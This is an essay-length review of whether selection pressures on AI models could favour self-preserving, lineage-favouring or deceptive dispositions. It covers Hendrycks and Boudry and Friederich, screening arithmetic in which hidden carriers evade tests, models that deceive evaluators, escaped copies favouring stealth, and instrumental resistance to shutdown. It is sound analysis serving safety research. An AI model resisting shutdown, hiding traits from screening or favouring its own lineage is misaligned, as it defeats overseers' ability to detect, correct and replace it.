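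Several of Hendrycks's expectations have come true since 2023. Many capable models exist side by side and have modified descendants, people give agents long and open-ended tasks, and AI systems do a substantial and growing part of designing their successors. Hendrycks also warned that rewards for appearing useful would encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes sycophancy as what selection on AI typically produces, but uses this as evidence against selfish AI, since a system that slavishly pleases its users does not appear to be trying to dominate them. There has been no general loss of human control over copying. In 2026 people still decide which systems get computing power, so Hendrycks's argument depends on whether selection by people has the same results as selection in the wild.

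### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers any non-random reproduction, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. Dog breeding also meets the minimal definition, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet dogs that attack people are often killed or at least never breed, and breeders have produced many meek, obedient breeds.

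They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space to show what the minimal definition leaves out. Each axis of this space is a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. One axis is how faithfully parents' traits pass to offspring. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether a small change in an organism usually makes only a small difference to its success. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Populations that score high on all of these, such as most animals, are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are another because they grow and conquer their neighbours without having offspring in any clear sense.

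AI development is some way from a standard case of natural selection. Digital copying introduces few errors, so new variants come mainly from designers, who can make large changes at once and sometimes start over. Traits also pass between lineages when companies borrow each other's methods, which mixes the lines of descent that selection depends on. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on foresight, which can guide both which variants arise and which reproduce. They think its influence on reproduction matters more. Even if every new model were a random variation on an old one, the outcome would still depend on what the people choosing between them wanted.

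Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are more fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. But domestication does not imply safety. Breeders have made some dogs aggressive on purpose, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal.

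Boudry and Friederich attribute a cocker spaniel's floppy ears to breeders' preferences. They find it gratuitous to add, from the replicator's side, that the spaniel's genes use the ears to manipulate breeders into copying them. Similarly, a popular AI model's weights spread because people like what the model does, and their spread is no evidence that the model has any tendency to promote its own line.

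In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay of the same name, Boudry (2025) admits that domestication can be superficial. Cattle still struggle when distressed, although people have bred them for thousands of years. Cattle inherited that instinct from wild ancestors. AI models have no wild ancestors, although they learn from text written by people, who do have them. Boudry wants developers to aim for systems without a hint of self-preservation.

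### Does competition take the choice away?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and argued that people who appear to be in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive. If one developer selects against selfishness, another can sell a more selfish and more successful product. By the time a problem is obvious, society may depend on the system too much to withdraw it, as it now depends on an internet that was never designed to be secure. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, since competition still determines which traits are selected when someone breeds an AI to be more competitive.

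Boudry and Friederich answer by pointing to industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete for customers who want to fly safely, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing revealed. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. Boudry adds that rivalry between states should not favour selfish AI either, since no government wants a weapon that might turn on it.

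These examples show that competition has no fixed effect on safety. They are less reassuring about a lineage-preserving disposition, because a plane crash is public and costs the airline money. Suppose a model slightly favours products built on its own family when asked to compare products. Customers might never notice, and the company would gain. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Darwin meant to show how much more nature can do than a breeder, but the remark also describes a weakness in domestication, since people can select for honesty only by selecting models that look honest.

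Boudry and Friederich discuss the related problem that developers do not understand how their models work inside. They reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA and still got what they wanted, although new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. But a breeder who deliberately selects for yield cannot also select against poison until somebody falls ill. Until then, the poison will become common only by chance if it has no effect on yield, but if it increases yield by protecting the plant from insects, the breeder will spread it without meaning to. Human choice can favour a lineage-preserving disposition in the same way, provided that people do not notice it and that it improves something they do notice.

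It therefore matters how well people can tell good behaviour from its imitation. In Lo and Zhao's model, if people fall below a minimum accuracy in directing help to the AIs that actually served them, selection favours no service to humans at all, even among lineages that cannot recover from a failure on their own.

### How much screening is enough

Screening can stop a lineage-preserving disposition from spreading even if it misses most of the models that carry it. Suppose the disposition lets models leave 10 per cent more copies per generation, perhaps because it makes them a little harder to replace, and developers test each generation and discard a fraction *s* of the carriers. A carrier then leaves 1.1 × (1 − *s*) copies for every copy an ordinary model leaves. They leave equal numbers of copies when *s* = 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1 per cent. If screening removes a larger share of carriers,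 selection acts against the disposition.

To cancel an advantage *a*, screening must catch a share *a*/(1 + *a*) of carriers in each generation. This break-even share is just under 1 per cent for an advantage of 1 per cent, a third for an advantage of 50 per cent, and half for a disposition that doubles the number of copies. Small differences from the break-even share compound over generations. If 10 per cent of models have the disposition at the start, its advantage is 10 per cent and screening catches 20 per cent of carriers, then carriers fall to about 3 per cent of models in ten generations. If screening catches only 5 per cent of carriers, they rise to about 15 per cent of models over the same period.

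So far the arithmetic supports Boudry and Friederich, since even a poor test can offset a modest advantage. But false alarms raise the share of carriers that a test has to remove. If the test also discards 5 per cent of harmless models, it has to remove 13.6 per cent of carriers to offset a 10 per cent advantage, because 1.1 × 0.864 ≈ 0.95. Infrequent testing also raises the share. Over three generations a 10 per cent advantage compounds to 33.1 per cent, so a developer who screens only every third generation has to remove about a quarter of the carriers each time.

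The calculation also assumes that all carriers are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of them show the disposition openly and the test catches 90 per cent of these, while the other 1 per cent show it so rarely that the test catches only 2 per cent of them. At first, screening removes 89 per cent of all carriers, almost ten times the break-even share. Relative to ordinary models, the total number of carriers falls by more than 98 per cent in four generations, because the open carriers nearly vanish. But the hidden carriers multiply by 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078 each generation. After four generations they make up nearly all the remaining carriers, and they keep increasing by almost 8 per cent a generation while the test flags few models.

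Hendrycks suggests that a selfish AI could hide its selfishness if it understands how people are selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that this is nearly circular, because an AI that hides selfish aims to survive already has them, and Hendrycks's argument was supposed to explain where those aims came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation needs the selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

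The charge of circularity holds for deliberate deception but not for the hidden carriers in the example, which need no aims and only have to be harder for the test to catch. For them to succeed, the disposition must already exist and bring an advantage, a hidden form of it must exist too, and developers must keep using the same test while that form spreads. A developer who changes the tests or retrains every model could reverse the trend in one generation, which a dog breeder cannot do.

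### Four settings for selection

Whether selection favours a lineage-preserving disposition depends on who or what is selecting. AI models face at least four kinds of selection, and a single model may go through several of them.

| Setting | What varies | Who or what chooses | When the disposition pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-driven training | A model's responses and the tendencies behind them | A scoring rule | When acting on it raises the score |
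| Choice by developers and customers | Models and products | People, going by what they can observe | When it makes a model more attractive or harder to replace, and screening misses it |
| AIs helping to design successors | Designs for the next model | AIs propose designs and people allocate computing power | When it wins resources, or when designers add it more often than they remove it |
| Copying outside human control | Escaped copies and their altered descendants | Whatever determines which copies keep running | When it saves more copies than it costs |

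In reward-driven training, no model has offspring and nothing counts copies. Only the score matters. Hendrycks describes an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing. Training could similarly make a model inclined to help its copies if developers trained several instances of it as a team and gave them a joint score. But the same training would reinforce helping any teammate, related or not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims that nothing in AI's learning algorithms would lead it to seek control over people. That seems too strong, since a task can reward taking control, just as the boat race rewarded driving in circles.

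Selection by developers and customers most clearly favours dispositions that make users attached to a model. Hendrycks mentions AIs that plead with users not to turn them off, that are unusually charming or that imitate a dead relative. Users may protest when the company tries to withdraw such a product, whether or not the AI has feelings or intentions. But they are protecting the version they know. If its replacement is a retrained descendant, a trait that preserves the current model can also delay the next generation of its lineage. Companies also have strong reasons to remove conspicuous misbehaviour. Boudry recalls that they rushed to correct chatbots that encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave a spouse, and notes that users now complain that some models are so cautious that they are boring.

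### A model of AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models a case in which each AI designs the next generation and people decide how much computing power the designs get. The usual mathematics of evolution assumes that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. But a redesigned AI may have little in common with its parent, so the paper places all possible programs on an infinite tree where branches never rejoin and no program appears twice.

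Write *Q*ₙₘ for the probability that program *m*, when it designs a successor, produces program *n*. Write *f*ₘ for the fitness of *m*, meaning the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants, and *y*ₘ(*t*) for the amount of *m* in generation *t*. Then

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

Each program's amount grows or shrinks by the factor *f*, and its successors divide the result in the proportions given by *Q*. People set *f* but not *Q*, which depends entirely on how the programs work.

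Immediate fitness is a poor guide to success in this model. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs mediocre successors, all with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line is ahead by 3 to 2. After two it is behind by 3 to 4, and after ten by 3 to 1,024. What matters in the long run is the lineage exponent

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞

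where *Z*ₙ(*s*) is the total amount of *n*'s descendants after *s* generations. It is the average factor by which the line grows per generation, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. If one line's exponent is lower than another's, its share of the population eventually falls to zero.

Average fitness can fall forever, for example if each program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself. Under two further assumptions, the model guarantees that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. The fitness that programs can reach must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes further copies. Locked copies preserve each success while other programs produce new designs that may be better or worse.

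In the example, suppose a tenth of A's successors are locked copies. They keep A's fitness of 3, so their amount triples each generation while B's line doubles, and by the sixth generation A's line is ahead by about 76 to 64. Under the two assumptions, locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population. This is a very simple kind of lineage preservation. But the model gives every program the same minimum tendency to lock, so the result does not show that selection would create that tendency where it was missing.

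The result on deception starts by splitting fitness into two parts:

*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D

Here *f*_C is the part of a program's fitness that comes from real capability, and *f*_D is the part that comes from misleading the people who evaluate it. If the two parts evolve independently and the earlier assumptions hold, both rise to their highest reachable values. Suppose capability can contribute at most 1 and deception at most 0.2. A fully capable and fully deceptive line then grows 1.2 times as fast per generation as an equally capable honest one, and after 20 generations it is about 38 times as large. Selection does not trade deception for capability, because in this model having more of one does not limit the other.

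The proposed remedy is to allocate computing power by objective criteria, such as automated performance tests, instead of human judgement, so that programs gain nothing by misleading human evaluators. Programs might still find ways to pass the tests without doing what the tests are meant to measure, as the racing boat did. The remedy also removes human judges, who can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. The conclusion also assumes that deception carries no penalty. If evaluators catch deceptive programs often enough, *f*_D is negative on average and selection works against deception, as in the screening calculation.

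A lineage-preserving disposition could take the place of deception in this equation if it helped a program win resources. If people allocate resources strictly by test scores, it would have to do this by raising the scores. But AIs that design successors also control inheritance, and a trait can spread through inheritance alone. Suppose a disposition has no effect on fitness, designers with it always build it into their successors, and designers without it do so by accident 1 per cent of the time. If no program has it at first, about 63 per cent will have it after 100 generations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In the Price equation, this whole change would be in the transmission term, not the selection term. Checking which designs people choose may therefore be less important in this setting than checking what the AI designers put into them.

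Even when average fitness converges, the model does not guarantee safety. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, a high average does not rule one out. The model also leaves out communication, alliances and any other effect of one lineage on another, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether AIs would help their relatives. It can be used to predict which lineages grow, but Hamilton's *b* would have to come from an extension that nobody has yet worked out.

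### Copying outside human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. They use an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier by shutting millions of robots inside a walled park. The robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. After enough generations, it would not be surprising if the robots resisted being switched off.

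An escaped model that makes perfect copies of itself, as most computer viruses do, produces no variation for selection to act on. bturtel expects escaped models to create variation by fine-tuning themselves or making slightly different versions, and predicts that selection would favour stealth, self-preservation, and recognising and cooperating with kin. The first escaped AIs would still depend on people for hardware, so the most successful might stay hidden and encourage people to build more data centres.

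The prediction about kin is plausible where relatives can help one another take servers from other lineages or avoid deletion by human defenders, but not where copies compete only with one another. Relatives can also be too similar. As Hendrycks points out, exact clones share every weakness, so a defence that stops one stops them all. Variation among copies makes a lineage less vulnerable, but it may weaken the copies' disposition to help one another.

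Feral AIs might not evolve blindly for long. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that understood its own situation well enough could plan its descendants by explicit criteria, and they ask why a superintelligent system would leave its future to a process as clumsy as natural selection. This would be another form of domestication, with AIs as the breeders. The traits they selected would depend on their goals, and evolutionary theory would no longer be much help in predicting those.

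### Copies that accept deletion

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the most detailed argument that competition would make copies sacrifice themselves for one another. The paper predates language models and considers emulations, which are hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims.

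The main advantage is productivity. People work best when rested and interested, so an employer could save an emulation in its best state, start a copy from it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times. A group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Because copies would not exist long enough for their values to drift, members could trust each other without courts or police. All of this requires emulations that do not object to deletion, since one that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

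In a competitive market, this advantage leads to more copies. Making another copy of an emulation is profitable as long as it earns more than its hardware costs to rent, so copying continues until wages fall and rents rise to the same level. Suppose that both settle at 1 unit a day. If each member of a superorganism produces 1.1 units a day, the superorganism can pay more than 1 for hardware. Its bids push up rents, and emulations that earn only 1 can no longer cover them. Even a modest advantage could therefore lead to superorganisms making up most of the population.

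Some people already believe that they survive if a copy of them does, and others would die for a cause, so Shulman does not assume that the willingness to die would have to evolve from nothing. An emulation that cared only about its own future copies would also have a reason to make those copies care about each other. If A makes B and C and values them equally, A does best when B and C value each other equally too. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar talk from the same year (Shulman, 2010), extends the argument to intelligent programs in general.

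This agrees with what Hamilton's rule implies for instances that a company can easily replace. But the argument is less informative about language models than about emulations. An emulation would inherit a human fear of death, so lines without that fear would have an advantage. Companies already end language-model instances routinely. If all competing models accept this, they don't differ in a way that selection can act on, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to become more devoted to their lineage.

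In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disagrees with Shulman about the drawbacks. He points out that organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales, as in a brain or a team, and much less on large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs will tend to develop different values, and correcting this may take a lot of resources. Constantly replacing them from one saved state avoids the problem but throws away what each has learned, and a copy that is good at the average task may be worse than a specialist at every particular task. Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts could bring most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson concludes, "I see no coordinate-by-values free lunch", but grants that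 workers copied from one well-trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

Hanson calls the copies of one person a copy clan. *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Econlib quotes, imagines emulations who know of billions of others just like themselves and can ask any of them for help. They feel like expatriates when they are among other clans. But copies who openly disagree come to see each other as different people, so clans may discourage disagreement.

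Other institutions would have reasons to resist such loyalty. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson notes that strong family clans cooperated well in farming societies, but that industrial economies suppressed them because they encouraged nepotism and kept people from moving to the jobs that suited them. Copy clans would have even stronger reasons to cooperate, so firms and cities would watch them closely and avoid depending on any one of them. A lineage known for favouring its own would lose work to lineages that treated outsiders fairly. Customers of today's AI companies could apply the same pressure, for example by refusing to let one instance of a model approve another's work, but only if they could tell when a model was favouring its relatives.

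## Telling a selected tendency from a lineage goal

If selection did act on AI lineages and favoured the models that best kept their line going, it would not follow that those models want their line to continue. Biologists have to make the same distinction with animals. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers lay, and a biologist may explain this by writing that a worker wants the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple, and her behaviour too rigid, for this to be literally true. Her hormones drive the behaviour, and the biologist's explanation describes its function, meaning the effect for which selection favoured it.

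Function and goal can differ even when an organism seems to aim at something. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant, and an experimenter with lamps can show that they follow the light. Selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit that correlates with light, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, an AI model might pursue its users' approval, and that approval might keep its lineage in use. Approval would then be the model's goal, and preserving the lineage would be at most the function of pursuing it.

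### Adaptation-executers and fitness-maximisers

The usual terms for this distinction come from the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, whose *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) describes organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. Selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to a particular situation. It built mechanisms in the individual's ancestors, and those mechanisms now produce the behaviour. Some of them do pursue goals, but these are goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". When a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what produces her taste for salt and how that taste suited the need for salt and its supply in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

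Contraception is the best-known example. Couples use it to satisfy desires that led to children for most of human history, without having the children. Adoptive parents spend years caring for a child who may be unrelated to them, because the wish to look after a child in their home does not depend on kinship. Single cases prove little, since spacing births can help a family and some people adopt their nieces and nephews. But people who deliberately stay childless are plainly not trying to maximise their fitness, and they are not mistaken about their own aims. Food is a milder example. An essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at Read the Sequences describes human taste buds as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, though people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate.

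Only past conditions explain evolved mechanisms, because past selection produced them. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) call it a seductive error to treat the "goal" of evolution as the organism's own goal, and add that behaviour stays adaptive only as far as present conditions resemble past ones. This suggests a way to tell a selected tendency from a lineage goal in AI. Suppose that for several generations companies kept the models whose users protested at their withdrawal, and that flattery won the most protests, so the surviving models flatter. If a company then starts retiring every model that flatters, a model that merely has the disposition will keep flattering and hasten the end of its line, while a model with a lineage goal would stop once it learned of the new policy.

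Tooby and Cosmides also doubt that any computational system could have "maximize your fitness" as a goal. This doubt seems too strong for AI, because a program can count the stored copies of a file and act to keep the number up. But a system can represent a goal without having it, just as biologists understand inclusive fitness but few try to maximise their own.

### Behaving as if maximising inclusive fitness

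Field biologists nevertheless predict much behaviour by asking what an inclusive-fitness maximiser would do. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) argues for this practice by proving links between two models, one of changing gene frequencies and one of a single decision-taker choosing the best action. Selection changes gene frequencies towards higher inclusive fitness. If the population reaches a point where no feasible mutation can spread, each individual acts so as to maximise its inclusive fitness. The decision-taker in the second model has correct prior expectations and updates them perfectly on new evidence.

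The argument requires additive effects and actor's control, the two assumptions that Birch isolated. It also requires that a trait's success does not depend on how common it is and that all individuals face the same set of problems. If these assumptions held for an AI lineage that had reached such an equilibrium, the lineage would be as predictable as if its members had a lineage goal, and whether they actually had one might make little practical difference in familiar conditions. Commercial models are unlikely to reach that equilibrium, since companies replace them long before every feasible variant has had a chance to spread.

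Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, show how much depends on the effects adding up. They compare what evolves in a population with what two rational players would choose in the same game. Each player values its own payoff plus *r* times its partner's. When effects add up, the match is perfect, because mutual help is the only equilibrium exactly when Hamilton's rule favours helping. (An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing alone.)

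Now suppose two helpers who meet each receive a bonus, *d*, with *r* = 0.5, *b* = 2, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.8. Two players who help each other each get 2 − 2 + 0.8 = 0.8, which they value at 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A player who stops helping gets 2 and leaves the partner with −2, an outcome that player values at only 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Inclusive-fitness maximisers who were already helping each other would therefore carry on. Selection would remove them, because even when nearly everybody helps, helpers average 0.8, while non-helpers meet a helper half the time and average 1.

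Okasha and Martens find a different quantity that does predict what evolves, with or without the bonus. This is a weighted sum of the player's own payoffs, with weight *r* on the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice as itself and weight 1 − *r* on the payoff it gets from the partner's actual choice. A player that maximises this sum cares nothing for its partner. But when effects are additive, the same helpful behaviour fits both this player and one that values its relatives, so watching an agent help would not reveal which kind it is.

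It may not be worth speaking of maximisers when interactions are more complicated. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, show that when effects are not additive, one can still define a quantity that selection maximises, but it no longer corresponds to fecundity or fitness. They consider the analogy with a maximising agent formally correct in such cases but unattractive.

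### When an organism resembles an agent

Okasha thinks that describing an evolved organism as an agent can be more than a figure of speech if the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall aim, normally its fitness. Two of Okasha's examples show how that unity can fail. Some male fruit flies carry a variant of the X chromosome that stops them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. This leaves them with far fewer viable sperm but benefits the variant. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it, as the fluke's life cycle requires. Anyone who treated the fly or the ant as a single agent pursuing its own reproduction would misunderstand it.

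Language models do poorly by this standard if the supposed goal is the survival of their lineage. Learning from text, practice on tasks, safety training and customers' choices all shape a model, and people have different reasons for each. For instance, developers may train a model to report its own faults, although accurate reports can hasten its replacement. The model is then more like the infected ant than the healthy one, because the trait benefits others rather than the lineage. Copies that evolved outside human control might have traits that more consistently serve one goal, since only traits that kept the copies running would last.

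In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Robert Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting aims and are still agents, so a plant or an ant with some internal conflict might be an agent too. This is a fair objection to making unity a strict requirement for agency, but the degree of unity can still indicate how far to trust predictions that assume a lineage wants something.

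Whether a particular animal represents a goal is a separate question that calls for experiments. Okasha describes two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The first is that the animal stops working for an outcome it no longer wants. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after being conditioned against the food, the pressing is a habit. The second is that the animal can learn that the food now depends on a different action. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict and doubts that anyone can write fully explicit criteria. Clever-looking behaviour is not enough to show that an animal represents a goal. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision when they take long detours to reach prey, even though they lose sight of the prey on the way and seem to plan the route in advance.

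Both of Dickinson's criteria apply to the earlier example of an AI instance that stalls over deleting the last copy of an older version's weights. An investigator could let the instance learn that a secure backup exists, so that stalling no longer saves anything. If it still stalls, it probably has a general reluctance to delete files. The investigator could also set up a case where the lineage survives only if the instance deletes the file, perhaps because the file is corrupted and will overwrite the good copies. An instance with a lineage goal should then delete it promptly.

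### Human evolution as evidence about training

AI safety writers treat the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want as a warning. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, compares training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness but produced minds that plan towards other goals. Training selects a neural network for its score on some measure, and it might likewise produce a system that plans towards its own goals. Those goals could match the measure throughout training and diverge from it later, as human desires diverged from reproduction once contraception existed.

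Others used the comparison to argue that AI could change suddenly. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* describes the scenario they call the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system rapidly becomes capable in many new domains while diverging from human values. Their precedent is the rapid rise of humans from apes to a spacefaring species. In 2023, Quintin Pope won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy for an essay rejecting this precedent.

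Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares evolution with learning within a lifetime. The animals of one generation together go through billions of steps of learning. What they learn is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction shift the balance of inherited traits only slightly. In AI training, each step changes the same weights that produce the behaviour, and the next step starts from the result. When a couple used contraception, evolution could only leave fewer of their genes in later generations, whereas a developer who notices unwanted behaviour can train against it at once.

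*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that people can still cite a historical case even if they can fully explain it. Otherwise, they would have to discard almost every comparison they use in forecasting. This seems right, within limits. Human evolution is still an example of strong selection for one thing producing minds devoted to other things, even if training has better means of correction.

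Billions of years of selection for inclusive fitness did not make it a human goal, so a few years of selection among model versions would be even less likely to make lineage survival a model's goal. That selection might instead produce a stand-in, such as attachment to a familiar persona or reluctance to lose records, which could still cause trouble. Direct training is a more plausible route to the goal itself, because a developer can reward whatever a program can measure, including the welfare of the model's relatives.

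### Inclusive fitness as a designed reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, rewarded learning agents for inclusive fitness. They gave each agent an invented genotype, a short sequence of numbers that affected only its reward. Relatedness, *h*, is the fraction of positions at which two genotypes match. An agent's reward for an encounter is its own payoff plus *h* times the other agent's payoff. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the other agent's by *b*, so it changes the helper's reward by *hb* − *c*, whatever the other agent does, and increases that reward when *hb* > *c*. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, but it follows from how the researchers defined the reward.

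One experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible genotype with six positions and two variants at each. Every agent repeatedly played every other, and itself, in a game where each could help at a cost. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see anyone's genotype or remember what an opponent had done. Each kept only a table of how rewarding each action had been against each opponent. They learned to help opponents for whom *h* was greater than *c*/*b*. When the researchers rewarded them for their own payoffs alone, they all stopped helping.

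The robots in Waibel and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern because the more successful ones left more descendants. Rosseau and colleagues' agents had no descendants. A pattern of help that fits Hamilton's rule therefore doesn't prove selection among lineages, since a designed reward can fully explain it. Rosseau and colleagues' agents also didn't have a lineage goal in any rich sense. The researchers put the concern for relatives in their formula, and the agent's table of numbers had no entry for kinship.

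The measure *h* also differs from relatedness in Hamilton's rule because it does not subtract the similarity of an average pair. In this population, the average pair matches at half the positions. An opponent that matches at four of the six positions has *h* = 2/3, but its relatedness is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/3. If the helper loses half of what the recipient gains, the designed reward favours helping this opponent and Hamilton's rule does not. So an agent that is generous to strangers of average similarity is more likely to have a reward of this kind than a selected disposition.

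In another experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart and belonged to eight communities, each with a single genotype. Agents helped more when most of their connections were inside their own community. Some helping appeared even without the inclusive reward.

Rosseau and colleagues propose rewards for future work in a simulated world with births, deaths and scarce food, to show two meanings a lineage goal could have. One rewards an agent for every time step in which at least one copy of its genotype is alive, with smaller rewards for related genotypes. Another rewards it for every living copy. If one of ten living copies dies, the first reward doesn't change, but the part of the second that comes from exact copies falls by a tenth. An AI whose only goal was the survival of its line would have no reason to save one copy among thousands.

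*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces reproduction with productivity, the rate at which an agent completes its tasks, and derives relatedness from the agents' tasks and goals. Two robots with entirely different software could then count as close relatives because they do similar jobs.

### Preservation as a means to other goals

An AI system may protect its copies because they are useful to it, even without selection among lineages or a reward for helping kin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to their goals. This is called instrumental convergence. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched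 off, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

The argument implies that an instance's support for its lineage would depend on the job it is trying to finish. An instance with an unfinished job has a reason to preserve whatever will finish it. That may well be another instance of the same model, but an unrelated model that would do the work equally well is worth just as much. An exact copy is an obstacle if its operator has told it to cancel the job.

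Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, rejects the argument because it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Evolved creatures have goals that persist across situations, and nearly all of them depend on staying alive. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it picks winning moves, and none has ever resisted being unplugged when it was about to win. Developers can make an AI's goals hold only while it is running and remain subject to further instructions. Boudry suggests they could also set the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that genes have interests because their future frequency depends on their effects, whereas nothing about a deployed language model's propagation depends on whether it deceives anyone.

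The criticism succeeds against the claim that intelligence alone brings a drive to survive. But the chess program is weak evidence, because its calculations cover only the board and cannot take being unplugged into account. An agent that reads company email and controls servers can learn that it will be shut down and act to prevent it. Conditional goals would solve the problem if developers could write them in, but developers train models and then have to check what the training produced. The instrumental argument requires only that an agent plan towards an outcome that a shutdown would prevent, not that it have a stake in replication. Readers who replied to *What Does AI Want?* made the related point that agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods.

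### Correlated choice between copies

Identical copies in similar situations tend to decide alike, which can make helping attractive to an instance that cares only about its own results. Suppose that two instances must each decide whether to pay *c* so that the other gains *b*, and that their choices match with probability *q*. An instance that helps can expect *qb* − *c*, and one that does not can expect (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping has the higher expected value when

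(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the choices have to match more than two thirds of the time.

This is Hamilton's rule with 2*q* − 1 in place of *r*, and the resemblance is exact. Okasha and Martens express *r* as the chance that a helper's partner helps, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner does. Here that is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. An experimenter who varied only cost and benefit could not tell the two explanations apart. (Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to count a partner's matching choice in favour of an act that does not cause it.)

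Correlated decisions and a lineage goal predict different behaviour when the recipient has no choice to make. A stored file that nobody is running cannot return a favour or decide in parallel, so correlation gives an instance little reason to protect it, while a disposition to preserve the lineage would. The predictions also differ when prompts lead two copies with the same weights to choose differently, or when an unrelated model reasons about a problem in the same way.

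### Imitation and training to cooperate

Language models learn from text in which people stand by their families, die for their comrades and plead for their lives. Boudry explains self-preserving behaviour in tests as the continuation of a story, in which the model supplies what a character in its position would do. A model could similarly protect another model that a prompt describes as its sibling or successor. Imitation can also reproduce the pattern that Hamilton's rule predicts. Human loyalty tends to weaken from brothers to cousins to strangers, perhaps because of kin selection among our ancestors, and a model that learned this pattern from novels would show it without having undergone kin selection itself.

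If a model is only imitating loyalty to its relatives, its behaviour depends on how another model is described to it, so a false description should work about as well as a true one. It should help an unrelated model described as its "sister" but not an exact copy described as a rival. Boudry grants that role-play with the same effects as deception is still dangerous in a system with access to people's email and bank accounts, and the same applies to role-played loyalty.

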